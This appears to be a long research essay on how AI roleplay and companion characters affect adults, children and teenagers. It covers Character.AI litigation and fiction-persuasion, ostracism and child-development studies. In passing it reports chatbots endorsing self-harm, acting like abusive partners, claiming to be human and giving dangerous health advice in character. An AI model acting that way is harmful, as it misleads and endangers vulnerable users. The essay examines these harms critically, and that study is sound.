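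Design and expression are hard to separate in a roleplay. A missing age check is clearly design, and an insult from a fictional captain looks like expression. When a character says "I'm no program," the statement could be either, because it belongs to the story but may come from a design decision to make every character seem human.

The ruling came at a stage when a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway made no finding that the chatbot caused the death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, highlights the words "at this stage", which left Conway room to decide otherwise later. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) called the decision a mistake.

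Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal immediately. FIRE, a free speech organisation, supported the request in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025). The Center for Democracy & Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation also supported it, but took no position on who should win. Conway refused in July 2025 because the lawsuit would continue even if the higher court reversed her, according to MLex's *Character.AI, Google denied immediate appeal in US teen suicide case* (2025).

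No higher court reviewed the question in that case. In January 2026 the parties agreed to settle, and the court dismissed the lawsuit but gave them 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agreement in principle also covered other families' lawsuits.

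In July 2026, Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* found that courts had not definitively answered the question. The next answer may come from a lawsuit over a shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence, which a victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

In August 2026 a judge declined to block a California law on addictive feeds, reasoning that a personalised feed for minors is a "mirror" of the user's interests and not speech (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). The civil liberties groups in Garcia's case also say that chatbot output reflects the user, but they take this as a reason to protect it. The comparison is loose, because a feed arranges posts while a character produces sentences.

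### What would settle the disagreement

Experiments won't settle the part of the dispute that is about values, such as how much freedom adults should give up to protect strangers. But supporters of all four views also rely on factual claims that researchers can test.

If knowing that a story is fiction protects people from it, the case for leaving fiction to its users is largely right about users who know, and companies could prevent much of the harm by keeping it clear that the roleplay is fiction. If people who know are hurt anyway, companies would have to change what characters say, which intrudes far more on the fiction.

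The group view also requires that the groups differ enough to justify different rules. How they differ matters too. Suppose younger children mistook stories for fact, while people with depression knew the stories were fiction but were still deeply hurt by insults in them. Both groups would be more susceptible than average, but a single safeguard for "vulnerable users" could easily fail one of them.

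The state view depends most on whether companies can find the people at risk without harming them. A company that looks for distress has to read private conversations, and it will sometimes mistake a tragic scene for a real crisis. Even when it is right, it can respond in a way that does harm. If a lonely man tells his AI companion that he is thinking about suicide and the app ends the conversation, he may learn not to mention it next time.

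## Does knowing that it is pretend protect the listener?

Most adults know that a novel is invented, so they are a good test of how much that knowledge protects people. If it protects them well, the main concern is people who lack it, but if it doesn't, some of the harm that looks like confusion could happen to anyone. Psychologists have measured what adults believe after reading fiction and how they feel when a computer treats them badly. Most of these experiments predate chatbots that can keep up a character, so they provide a baseline for adults, but applying them to AI roleplay takes some guesswork.

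### False facts in an invented story

Gerrig and Prentice wrote a short story called "The Kidnapping" for *The Representation of Fictional Information* (1991). Its characters talk about the real world, and the researchers gave different readers true and false versions of the same remarks. The false versions included claims that most mental illness is contagious and that brushing your teeth is bad for them. Readers then judged whether statements about the world were true. They took longer to judge a statement if the story had contained the false version.

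In a second experiment, readers also kept the story's facts partly separate from the rest of what they knew. Gerrig and Prentice concluded that people store these facts in a hybrid form, partly mixed with their other knowledge and partly apart from it. In the terms of Gendler's account of pretence, the story was only partly quarantined.

In *Learning Facts From Fiction*, Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003) looked for mistakes rather than slower answers. People read a series of short stories and took a general knowledge test a little later. They used the stories as a source of answers, even where a story contradicted fairly well-known facts.

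Warnings did little to stop this. Elizabeth Marsh and Lisa Fazio tested them in *Learning errors from fiction* (2006). In their first experiment, telling students that fiction contains errors did not make them rely on it less. In the second, they warned everyone and made some of the stories easier to read, to leave readers more attention for spotting mistakes, but this didn't help either. Readers repeated fewer errors only in the third experiment, when they had to check the stories for errors as they read, and even then the stories misled them to some extent.

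These results are less strange than they sound, because knowing that Brad doesn't exist doesn't help a reader judge whether mental illness is contagious. Novelists get most of their background facts right, and people sensibly learn from them about places and periods they have never seen. Knowing that a story is fiction is therefore a poor guide to which of its claims to reject. Similarly, when the village healer tells a user to throw out her tablets, the user can be certain that the healer is imaginary and still wonder whether the herbs work.

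What readers already know may matter more than whether a story is labelled as fiction. For *What readers bring to the processing of fictional texts* (1997), Prentice, Gerrig and Bailis gave students a story full of weak claims, set either at their own school or at another one. The story shifted students' beliefs only when it was set at the other school. The researchers argued that readers have to make an effort to disbelieve what they read, and that a familiar setting prompts them to do it. But later experiments did not reproduce the difference and found that stories changed beliefs in both settings.

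### What absorption does

Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, studied opinions that a story implies without stating. A cruel roleplay character conveys opinions in a similar way, since it rarely argues that the user is worthless and simply treats him that way.

Their main story, adapted from a true account, describes a psychiatric patient who stabs a little girl to death in a shopping mall. Some students read it as a piece from a fiction magazine and others as a newspaper report. Afterwards the students estimated how common such killings are and said how much freedom psychiatric patients should have. They also filled in a 15-item scale measuring "transportation", the researchers' word for being absorbed in a story through attention, feeling and mental images.

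In the first experiment, with 97 students, the more absorbed half gave higher estimates of violence than the less absorbed half, by about 0.4 standard deviations. In a later experiment with 274 students, the gap was about 0.3. When another 69 students went back through the story and circled anything that seemed false to them, the more absorbed half made about 4 circles each, compared with more than 10 for the less absorbed half.

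Green and Brock checked whether people who already feared violence found the story more gripping. The views that 50 students had stated some weeks before reading did not predict how absorbed they became.

The fiction label generally made no difference to absorption or beliefs. Many students ignored the label, which might explain this. About a third of those in the large experiment could not say correctly afterwards whether the story was true. In the last experiment, Green and Brock therefore made students circle "fiction" or "nonfiction" before they started and then told them the correct answer. This experiment used a different story, a gentle one about a boy and his dog stranded on an iceberg. Only one of the 84 students in the fiction group later got the label wrong.

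The iceberg story moved readers' views on loyalty and friendship by about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with people who had not read it. Again the researchers found no difference between those who took it as history and those who took it as fiction. But with only about 80 readers in each group, they would usually have missed a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, so the label may offer a little protection. There is a hint of this in the experiment with 69 students, where, among those who remembered the label, those who thought the murder was real agreed more with two of the opinions the story implied.

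Distraction had a clearer effect. Green and Brock asked some students reading the iceberg story to look for words too difficult for a ten-year-old. These students were less absorbed, and their views changed less. A roleplayer who keeps stopping to correct the chatbot's prose may also be less absorbed and less influenced.

All of this is carry-over, since the students knew what they were reading and their opinions shifted anyway. Students who enjoy thinking hard were no less susceptible than the others. Women were more absorbed than men in the murder story, but not in the iceberg story. A researcher who had used only the murder story might have reported that women are more vulnerable to fiction. Green and Appel (2024), reviewing later work, treat absorption as depending on the person, the text and the situation together.

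### Two weeks later

Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, predicted that a story's claims would become more persuasive in the time after people read it. They reasoned that knowing "this is only a story" gives people a reason to discount its content, but that they may forget this sooner than they forget the content. Psychologists call the result a sleeper effect.

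Researchers changed the setting of the story "The Kidnapping" to Heidelberg, added a love story and had 58 people read it. Each reader encountered eight true and eight false claims about the real world. Another 23 people read an unrelated story. All participants used a nine-point scale to rate their agreement with statements about the topics of those claims. Half did this right after reading, and the other half did it two weeks later.

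| Readers' agreement with the truth, compared with people who read the other story | Straight away | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Where "The Kidnapping" had a true claim | No change | 0.15 points higher |
| Where it had a false claim | 0.34 points lower | 0.61 points lower |

The gap between the two rows grew from 0.34 to 0.76 points. Whether a claim was true or false explained about 7% of the relevant variation at first and 28% later (partial eta squared of .07 and .28). Readers were also a little less sure of their answers on the false claims right after reading, but this doubt had mostly gone two weeks later.

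The evidence for the growth is weaker than the paper's title implies. Part of the growth comes from the true claims. The extra drop of 0.27 points for the false claims is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it could fairly easily be chance. Appel and Richter also didn't test whether people had forgotten that the claims came from a story. They suggested a good test, which is to remind people of the source just before they answer and see whether the effect disappears.

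Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, combined 14 studies that compared stories with plain messages such as brochures. Stories were slightly more persuasive, by 0.14 standard deviations immediately and 0.16 at follow-up, two months later on average. They had no reliable advantage in changing factual beliefs at either point, but did better at changing attitudes, intentions and, later, behaviour. The steady gap is a reason to doubt that stories generally become more persuasive with time. But this isn't a direct test of Appel and Richter's claim, because the gap could also stay steady if the effects of stories and plain messages both grew or both faded. Nearly all of the studies were about health, and some used true stories.

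If the sleeper effect is real, it matters most for false advice. A user who dismisses a fictional healer's advice at first may still be at risk from it a month later. It is still unclear how people separate fact from fiction, and *Memory of fictional information* (2023) argues that remembering where information came from cannot by itself explain it.

### When the character answers back

Green and Brock came closest to roleplay when they told some students to read the murder story like an actor preparing for a part. The instructions ended with "You are now Joan Mason!", the name of the murdered girl's sister. In the large experiment, the students did try to become Joan, or her brother John if they were men. They rated their efforts at 47 out of 60 on average, compared with 33 for students given ordinary instructions. Yet they were no more absorbed in the story than the others, and their opinions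 were no closer to the story's. So imagining oneself as a character does not automatically make a story more persuasive.

However, Joan's part was already written, and nobody in the story could speak to the student. An AI character differs from a fixed text in several ways that could change the result.

A roleplay character can make claims about the user, whereas "The Kidnapping" contained no claims about its readers. The pirate captain, for example, calls the user's own deckhand a coward. If people resist claims about things they know well, as the school experiment suggested, a confident user might find this claim unusually easy to reject. A user who has long suspected that he is a coward lacks that defence, because the claim agrees with what he thinks he knows about himself.

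A character can also respond to doubt. A reader who doubts a written claim that tooth brushing is harmful gets no further argument from the text. If a user tells the healer that a doctor prescribed the tablets, the model answers that objection as a healer who distrusts doctors. But the user first has to put the objection into words, which absorbed readers seem not to do. Interaction might therefore protect some people but gradually overcome the doubts of others.

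Appel and Richter's participants read 19 pages once, whereas someone who talks to the same character every night for months may encounter the same idea hundreds of times, in scenes the model has tailored to their history. This probably has a larger effect than one short story, but experiments with fixed texts can't show how much larger.

### Left out by a computer

An insult can hurt without changing what the listener believes. Psychologists have studied this with Cyberball, a computer game of catch in which the participant controls one of three figures. In one condition, everyone gets a fair share of the throws. In the other, the participant receives the ball once or twice at the start and then never again.

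Being excluded from an online game is a small slight, but it affected players within minutes in a study by Kipling Williams and his students. *The Pain of Exclusion*, his article in Scientific American, reports that 1,486 people from 62 countries took part. The excluded players were sad and angry, and reported a weaker sense of belonging, lower self-esteem, and less control and meaning in their lives. These players thought the other figures in the game were people.

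In *How low can you go?* (2004), Zadro, Williams and Richardson convinced some participants in a ball-throwing game that they were playing against a computer. Being left out affected them about as much as it affected participants who believed they were playing with people. In a second study, the researchers also told some participants that the other players, human or computer, were following a script. These participants had no reason to take exclusion personally, since the other players couldn't choose where to throw, but they found it about as unpleasant as participants who weren't told about a script. Zadro and colleagues took this as strong evidence that people have a primitive, automatic sensitivity to the slightest hint of exclusion.

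Weschke and Niedeggen (2013), in *The Effect of the Physical Presence of Co-Players on Perceived Ostracism*, made the game more believable by putting the supposed fellow players in the room. Excluded participants did not report feeling any worse than those who played the standard version, though their brain responses differed. Belief in the other players seems to affect reported feelings less than one would expect.

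The Cyberball findings suggest that knowing there is nobody behind a character may do little to stop the initial hurt of a rejection in AI roleplay. But a Cyberball player isn't pretending, and he really does not get the ball. A roleplayer also knows that the scene is a story, perhaps one he asked for, and this might protect him even if knowing that no person is there does not. A bad mood just after a game also doesn't show lasting harm. A roleplayer who feels briefly hurt when a fictional captain throws his character off the ship may still have enjoyed the roleplay.

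Clinicians have built a treatment on the idea that words can affect a listener who knows the speaker is artificial. In AVATAR therapy, a person who hears distressing voices faces a computer-generated character that speaks as the voice, and knows that a therapist is operating it. The exercise would have little point if knowing this stopped the character's words from having any effect. But the therapist chooses those words for the patient's benefit and can stop at any moment, so the therapy doesn't show that a hostile character is safe, or good practice, for someone alone with an app.

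### Grief for a companion known to be artificial

Attachment is harder to study in a laboratory because it takes time to form. Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, had an unusual chance to observe it in 2023, when a companion app called Soulmate closed. Users had a few days' notice. Banks obtained ethics approval in about 24 hours and posted a request on their forum, and dozens of people contacted her.

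One of them, called Mike in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?*, had created a companion named Anne. "I feel like I'm losing the love of my life," he said. Banks found deep grief among the users she heard from, even though they understood that the chatbot was not a person. She paraphrases them as saying that the connection might not be real, but their feelings about it were.

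People who answer such a request are probably more attached than the average user, so the interviews can't show how common this grief is. They show that it can coexist with a correct understanding of the software. But they concern the loss of a character, not anything hurtful it said. Better evidence on hurtful statements comes from a study by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and her colleagues of nearly 600 Reddit posts about Replika and mental health from 2017 to 2021. Many users praised the app for its support. Many also found it unsettling when their companion told them it was lonely and missed them, and some said it behaved like an abusive partner. A few reported replies that endorsed self-harm. The posts predate the spread of today's language models, whose characters are much more convincing.

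Rose Guingrich at Princeton asked dozens of people who had never used an AI companion to try one for three weeks, and compared them with people who played word puzzles. As of May 2025, she had seen no harm to social health, and users who credited the chatbot with qualities such as consciousness reported more positive effects. The trial was still running, and three weeks with a new app is very different from a year with a companion such as Anne. Still, these early results are a reason not to treat belief in the character as a simple measure of danger.

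### Reminders that the chatbot is not human

New York and California have required some companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a person. Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, a media researcher at Michigan State University, criticised this approach in an opinion paper in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026. They combined findings about how people use chatbots with inferences about what a reminder would do, and reported no new experiment.

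They first note that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached regardless, as Banks's interviews illustrate. They then argue that reminders might even strengthen the attachment. In the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, Campos-Castillo says that users open up to a chatbot because they believe that a machine, unlike a person, won't judge or tease them. Confiding in someone makes people feel closer to them.

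Reminders that a companion is artificial may also cause distress. Some users are comforted by a companion but saddened that it isn't real, and a reminder may bring up that sadness just when they have come for comfort. In *Ask the expert* (Higley, 2026), Campos-Castillo raises the more serious possibility that a reminder could add to suicidal thoughts in someone who feels that the chatbot is all they have. This concern rests partly on a young person's final message, which expressed a wish to join the chatbot. One message is a reason for caution, but it can't show that a reminder would have made things worse.

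Two parts of the argument seem to conflict. If reminders fail because users already know that the chatbot isn't human, it is hard to see why hearing it again would make them confide more. Both could be true if a reminder changes what a person is thinking about without teaching them anything. A widow knows that her husband is dead, and it can still hurt to fill in her marital status on a form. But if reminders can change what people think about, they might also do some good, which weakens the case that they are useless.

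Research on fiction suggests what kind of reminder might help. In Marsh and Fazio's research, general warnings failed, but checking particular claims helped. Appel and Richter thought that a reminder of the source might work when someone is deciding what to believe. So a notice every three hours that the healer is an AI may do very little, while a message about the tablets when the user says she is thinking of stopping them could do more.

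Campos-Castillo says there is no clear evidence that reminders prevent attachment. She and Laestadius want researchers to find out when to send reminders, since they expect them to do less harm in less emotional conversations. An experiment could randomly assign users to regular reminders, reminders only in calm moments, or none, and track their mood, their attachment and how much they confide. It would have to record what each reminder interrupted, because a notice in the middle of a sea battle may only be annoying, but the same words could feel like a rebuff to someone who has just told his companion that he has nobody else.

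## Children: telling pretend from real, and learning from stories

Adults pick up some false facts from stories they know are invented, and they can still be hurt when a computer leaves them out of a game. Children might not even realise that a story is invented. However, they learn very early that pretending isn't real, although people often assume that young children believe nearly everything. If they did, a notice saying that a character is made up would do little for them. In at least one respect, children become easier to mislead as they get older.

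### Pretend games and realistic acting

*The Red Spots Are Now Lava, We Shouldn't Step on Them* (Andrási and Király, 2023) reviews how young children come to understand pretence. Infants of 15 months notice when someone breaks the logic of a pretend scene, for example by pretending to drink from a cup that nobody has pretended to fill. By three, children can separate pretence from reality and one pretend game from another. Preschoolers also keep track of who is playing. A child who has declared the red spots on a rug to be lava expects the other players to avoid them, but not a visitor who never heard the rule. It is less clear how well children under three keep pretence and reality apart, though hours of pretending don't seem to leave them with mistaken beliefs.

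Children get a lot of help in telling pretend from real. People who pretend with a child tend to hold eye contact, smile at odd moments and exaggerate their voices and movements. Goldstein and Bloom (2015), in *Is It Oscar-Worthy?*, point out that realistic acting has none of these signals, and young children understand it much less well than pretend play. Until they are about five, they almost always think an actor playing a sad person feels sad.

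Goldstein and Bloom showed 46 children aged three to five pairs of short clips of an actor saying the same line, once naturally and once with big gestures and smiles at the camera. Adults thought the natural version was better. The three- and five-year-olds had no preference, and the four-year-olds preferred the exaggerated one.

A chatbot playing a pirate captain is more like a realistic actor than a parent at a toy tea party, because it writes the threats a convincing captain would make. Adults can also confuse an actor with a role. Hugh Laurie, who played a doctor on television, has said that people often ask him for medical advice.

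Pretend anger may be especially hard for young children to recognise. Serrat, Amadó and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Emotional Expressions*, showed silent videos of children playing to 79 children aged three to eight. In some videos a child pretended to be angry with a doll that had knocked down a tower of blocks, and in others a child playing a baby pretended to be sad. The three- to five-year-olds recognised the pretend sadness but had more trouble with the pretend anger, although everyone in the study could pick out an angry face in a drawing. Young children might therefore think a roleplay character's anger is real even if they can tell when its sadness is pretend. But the finding may not apply to chats, where children may have only words to judge by, because the study used silent videos of other children.

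### Doubting true things

Children also make the opposite mistake of doubting things that are real. *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction* (Woolley and Ghossainy, 2013) argues that children are as likely to doubt as to believe when they judge whether something new is real, and calls them "naïve skeptics". It suggests that children are poor judges of how much they know. Suppose the pirate mentions that some sharks glow in the dark, which is true. An adult who has never heard of this may realize that she knows very little about sharks, while a six-year-old may decide that there are no such sharks because he would know about them.

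*The Role of Book Features in Young Children's Transfer of Information* (Strouse, Nyhout and Ganea, 2018) cites a similar pattern in children aged four to eight, who more often called improbable events impossible than accepted impossible events as possible.

Not all of the evidence points this way. *Is it real or is it fiction?* (Martarelli and Mast, 2013) tested children aged three to eight and reported a bias toward reality. *Reality Status Judgments of Real and Fantastical Events in Children's Prefrontal Cortex* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes television research that found errors in both directions. Some three-year-olds think the objects they see are inside the television set, while children of five and under have also assumed that everything on television is fictional. The direction of the mistake therefore probably depends a good deal on what researchers ask about.

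Li and colleagues showed 40 cartoon clips to adults and to children of about six and a half, and asked whether each event could happen in real life. The children were about as accurate as the adults but took roughly two seconds to answer, while the adults took less than one. Only 13 children gave usable answers, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference in accuracy. The children were also asked directly, which nobody does in a lively roleplay, so a child who could give the right answer may never think about the question there.

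Doubting that a strange creature is real is also different from doubting what a speaker says. *Epistemology for Beginners* describes experiments in which three-year-olds kept trusting someone who had misled them up to ten times in a row. Children become much better at rejecting false statements around age four or five.

From about that age, experience can make children more careful. In Orticio, Meyer and Kidd's *Exposure to detectable inaccuracies makes children more diligent fact-checkers of novel claims* (2024), children aged four to seven looked at more evidence before accepting a new claim if they had just heard statements they could tell were false. The more false statements they had heard, the more they checked. A character that is nearly always right about dinosaurs might therefore make a child less careful when it is wrong about medicine. To check what a character says, a child also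 usually has to leave the chat and ask somebody.

### The creature in the box

Experiments showing that three-year-olds can tell real things from pretend ones often used harmless objects, such as biscuits and cups. In 1991, the psychologist Paul Harris and his colleagues tried something more frightening. They asked four- and six-year-olds to pretend that a box contained a creature, and some of the children were told to imagine a monster. The children agreed that the creature was only pretend, but they were wary of the box afterwards, and some went to look inside when the experimenter left them alone with it.

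Harris and his colleagues concluded that imagining the creature had tempted the children to think it might be there. On that interpretation, quarantine had partly failed. The children may instead have felt afraid without believing it was there, as adults do at horror films. According to Taylor and Mottweiler's *Imaginary Companions* (2008), Harris is among the researchers who have since argued that strong feelings about fantasy are not evidence of confusion.

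The peeking is harder to explain by fear alone, but it doesn't require much belief. Opening a box takes little effort, so a child who is bored, or who thinks there is a one in a hundred chance of finding a monster, has reason enough to look. Belief and fear call for different responses in AI roleplay. If a frightening character leaves a child half-believing it is real, a parent can help by explaining how chatbots work. If the child is only scared, it would be better to avoid the frightening scene at bedtime.

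### What children learn from stories

In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) read stories containing correct and incorrect facts to children in their first years of school, and later gave them a general knowledge test. Children of all ages answered more questions correctly if they had heard the right answer in a story, but only the older ones repeated the stories' errors.

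The older children remembered the source of the false facts better than the younger ones did, so forgetting the source does not seem to explain why older children repeated more false facts. Fazio and Marsh's explanation is that even young children benefit from correct facts because these remind them of something they already half know, whereas learning a false fact requires forming a new memory, which older children do better. If a village healer in a roleplay says that tablets are bad for you, an eight-year-old may be more likely than a five-year-old to repeat it the next week, and may still remember that a made-up healer said it.

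Repetition seems to make statements more believable at every age. According to Vanderbilt University's *Study shows that repeated statements are more often judged to be true* (2020), Lisa Fazio and her team found that five-year-olds, ten-year-olds and adults were all more likely to judge a statement true if they had heard it before. The effect was similar in all three groups, and prior knowledge didn't protect them from it.

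However, children don't carry over everything from a story. Strouse and colleagues give the example of cavies, a type of South American rodent. If the cavies in a picture book talk and wear clothes, the child has to work out that real cavies do neither but may well eat what the book says they eat. Fantastical settings make children less likely to apply what they learn about biology or solving problems, though they seem to matter less for physics. If this holds for roleplay, an AI playing a classmate in an ordinary school could influence a child's ideas about real life more than one playing a dragon, even though the dragon looks more alarming to a parent.

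### Invented friends

Imaginary companions are a natural comparison for AI characters. Taylor and Mottweiler report that about 65% of children have had one by the age of seven, or 37% if toys are excluded. The companions included a 160-year-old businessman and a flying dolphin who lived on a star.

In a study of 86 children with invisible friends, 83 showed no sign of confusion about whether the friend was real, two were a little unclear, and one seemed to think the friend was real. In about 40% of the interviews, children made unprompted remarks such as "He's not in real life." These results may slightly overstate the children's understanding, because the interviewers asked about "a pretend friend", which told the children that the friend was pretend. Most of the children came from white, middle-class American families.

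Many of these companions argue, boss the child about and refuse to leave. One girl complained that hers "hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair". So children can live with an unpleasant character and still know that it is invented. But the child also invents the unpleasantness, and presumably no more of it than she can stand. In an AI roleplay, the software writes the character's lines without information about how much unpleasantness she can stand.

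Some children will also take up a character that someone else supplies. In *My Neighbor*, a researcher introduced children to an invisible boy named Hikaru. Six of the 26 children who already had imaginary companions talked about him as a living being and interacted with him without prompting. When the researchers asked similar questions about an invisible stone, the children's answers were no better than chance, so they weren't just agreeing that invisible things are alive. These children may take to AI characters more readily than most, but nothing in Taylor and Mottweiler's interviews suggests that they would be more confused about them.

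### How a chatbot differs from a toy or a book

A chatbot can surprise a child, ask her questions and use her answers in the story, whereas she makes up a stuffed tiger's words herself and a picture book's words never change. If she tells a chatbot playing a pirate that she is afraid of the dark, the pirate may lock her in a dark hold in the next scene.

A chatbot also doesn't reliably show when the game has stopped. A father playing a monster drops the growl and uses his own voice when he notices that his daughter is frightened. A chatbot may use the same voice or typeface throughout, so if it is playing a pirate and says "You're up late," the child can't tell whether the remark is part of the story or about her real bedtime.

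The character's own status is also unclear. A child who says that a toy tiger can't hear her is right. When an AI plays a tiger, there is no tiger, but something does take in what she says and reply to it, so whether it can hear her is a hard question, even for adults.

### Speakers, robots and chatbots

Children used talking machines before language models became common. *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (Kim, Chin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that five- to seven-year-olds attributed thoughts and feelings to smart speakers and regarded them as part of family life.

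Robots can also put pressure on children. Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, adapted a classic experiment in which people answer easy questions about what they see after hearing others give the wrong answer. In the adult part, described in Gizmodo's *Robot Peer Pressure Is the Newest Tech Threat to Children*, 60 people answered alone, with three other people, or with three small humanoid robots. On two out of three questions, the companions all gave the same wrong answer. The adults often went along with other people but not with the robots. Children aged seven to nine, tested in the same way, did go along with the robots.

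This is good evidence that children and adults respond differently to an artificial speaker. But it concerns what the children said, and a child may repeat a wrong answer to fit in without believing it. Three robots in a room probably also exert more pressure than one character on a screen.

Kim and colleagues had 23 American children aged five and six make up stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda whose lines came from GPT-4. Each child told one story with Fluffo, one with a parent and one with both. Afterwards the researchers asked yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and the parent could do, with five questions on each kind of ability.

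| Average number of "yes" answers out of 5 | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, hearing and other senses | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Feelings such as happiness and sadness | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| Imagination, such as pretending and joking | 3.7 | 4.6 |
| Knowing, such as understanding and learning | 4.4 | 4.9 |

The children believed Fluffo had many mental abilities, though fewer than their parents. Some of those answers are defensible, since the system did receive their speech. The scores for feelings are more worrying, because a child who thinks Fluffo can be sad may find it hard to dismiss a character who says it hurts when she closes the app. Even among children of nearly the same age, these scores ranged from 0 (no feelings) to 5 (every feeling on the list).

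Kim and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Children who, when alone with Fluffo, had more activity in one region involved in thinking about other minds reported feeling more scared at the end. The researchers call this finding exploratory. It rests on 18 children, most of whom were hardly scared, and the children rated their mood only once, after all three stories.

The evidence on older children includes a review of 35 studies, *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026). In eight of the studies, children held what the researchers call a "dual consciousness". A child might explain that people had programmed the chatbot and then ask it what its favourite colour was. Jayathilake and Ma interpret this as willing suspension of disbelief. In other studies, children said a silent chatbot was tired, scared or dead, which could be play, though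 that isn't clear. Making a character look less human may do little to stop children from treating it as having a mind, since they also did this with talking trees and an emu.

The review suggests that children recognise a chatbot's standard disclaimers only from about seven, which would make them ineffective for the youngest users. But this finding comes from two studies, and few of the 35 reviewed studies included children under six, so younger children may recognise disclaimers too. From about seven, children also confided in chatbots, sometimes about family conflicts or suicidal thoughts. Some felt stupid because a chatbot worked faster than they did, so a character can make a child feel bad without being hostile.

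*Lilo* (Elbaum, Malik and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to hostile roleplay. The researchers built a practice group chat in Hebrew for non-autistic children aged 9 to 11, and 28 children tried it. An AI character called Sagi refuses to invite his friend Reut to a boys-only birthday party and brushes off objections with lines such as "you're weak". A third character, Lilo, coaches the child in calming the argument. The researchers told the children that Sagi and Reut were AI and asked them to imagine that they were friends.

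Most of the children interviewed thought the two sounded like real children, while others found them obviously artificial. After sessions of about 18 minutes, the children rated their ability to cope with unpleasant messages at 5.8 out of 7 on average, up from 4.9. The study had no comparison group, and the children gave their ratings to the person who had just run the session, so politeness may explain part of the rise.

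One girl told Elbaum and colleagues that she had failed to make peace between her friends that day, but thought she had learned how by helping "someone who isn't real". Parents would welcome that lesson, but a child who can learn to make peace from an invented quarrel could presumably also learn from one to exclude people.

### The likeliest harms at each age

Whether children are more susceptible than adults depends on what researchers measure. The seven- to nine-year-olds gave in to robots that adults resisted. Repetition affected five-year-olds and adults about equally, and older schoolchildren learned more false facts from stories than younger ones did. A supporter of age limits can fairly cite the robot finding, but together these findings do not show that general vulnerability declines steadily with age.

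The most likely harm to children under about five is that they take a character's words as sincere. They can recognise pretend play, but they rely on signals that a chatbot may not give, and the youngest keep trusting speakers who mislead them. Researchers have also studied chatbots less with this group than with any other. Many of these children can't read, so they would mostly meet AI characters through smart speakers and toys.

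Most children between about five and eight know that the story is invented, and fear that lasts after it ends seems a greater danger than believing it. But a character's claims about itself, such as "I'm no program," may still mislead a child who knows that the pirates in the story aren't real.

The risks for children aged about eight to twelve look more like those for adults. These children can remember a false claim well enough to repeat it, may go along with what artificial companions say, and may confide in a character and then care how it replies. These age bands are rough and rest partly on research about books, television and robots.

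None of these studies measured how children respond when an AI character is seriously hostile to them or encourages something dangerous, and researchers have good reasons not to expose children to that. Kim and colleagues checked every line before Fluffo spoke it. Elbaum and colleagues told each child at the end that they had designed Sagi to be confrontational. They measured how confident the children felt straight afterwards, but didn't check whether any were still upset later that day.

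In a safe experiment, researchers could have a puppet, an audiobook and an AI character deliver the same mildly unkind line, then ask children and their parents about it the next day. To study anything worse, they would probably have to use existing chats that families donate, as Yu and colleagues did with users aged 13 and over.

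## Adolescents: characters, closeness and imitation

Most teenagers can tell an invented character from a real person, so if they are easier to hurt than adults, confusion probably isn't the reason. They may care more about being accepted, form stronger attachments, copy characters more readily, or act on a feeling before it passes.

Teenagers' beliefs about the software are less settled than their beliefs about the story. In a survey of 1,009 British teenagers who use AI companions, 77% thought that companions can't feel, but 56% thought that they can think or understand, according to Bangor University's *New report shines a light on how teenagers are using AI companions*. The second belief isn't foolish, and many adults share it, but it may make an insult worse. A chess player who thinks a program understands chess will take it seriously when it calls his move a blunder, even though it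 has no feelings about him. A teenager who thinks a character understands him could take its opinion of him just as seriously.

### How many teenagers meet harmful lines

Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions range from 8% to nearly 80%, mostly because researchers define companions differently. *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (Robb and Mann, 2025), the Common Sense Media survey behind the 52% figure for regular use, counted ChatGPT if a teenager used it as a companion. *Talking to machines* (Herbert, Lister and colleagues, 2026), a survey for Australia's eSafety Commissioner, counted only products marketed as companions. The British researchers also used a broad definition, and most of their respondents named ChatGPT, according to Tech Policy Press.

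| | Robb and Mann | Bangor University | Herbert and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People surveyed | 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 | 1,009 British users aged 13 to 18 | 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17 |
| Have ever used a companion | 72% | About 79% of the teenagers screened | 8% (78% had used an assistant such as ChatGPT) |
| Serious or personal talk | 33% of users had chosen a companion over a person for a serious matter | 52% of users had confided something serious | 22% of users of any chatbot had talked about feelings or challenges |
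| Bad experiences | 34% of users had felt uncomfortable with something a companion said or did | No figure | 20% of users of any chatbot had had a potentially harmful or inappropriate interaction |

The figures for roleplay are much closer together. Of all the American teenagers surveyed, 12% used companions for roleplay or imaginative scenarios. In Australia, 10% of chatbot users aged 13 to 15 and 11% of those aged 16 and 17 had roleplayed with one, or about 9% of all the teenagers surveyed. So roughly one teenager in ten has tried AI roleplay, and many may have done it with a general assistant.

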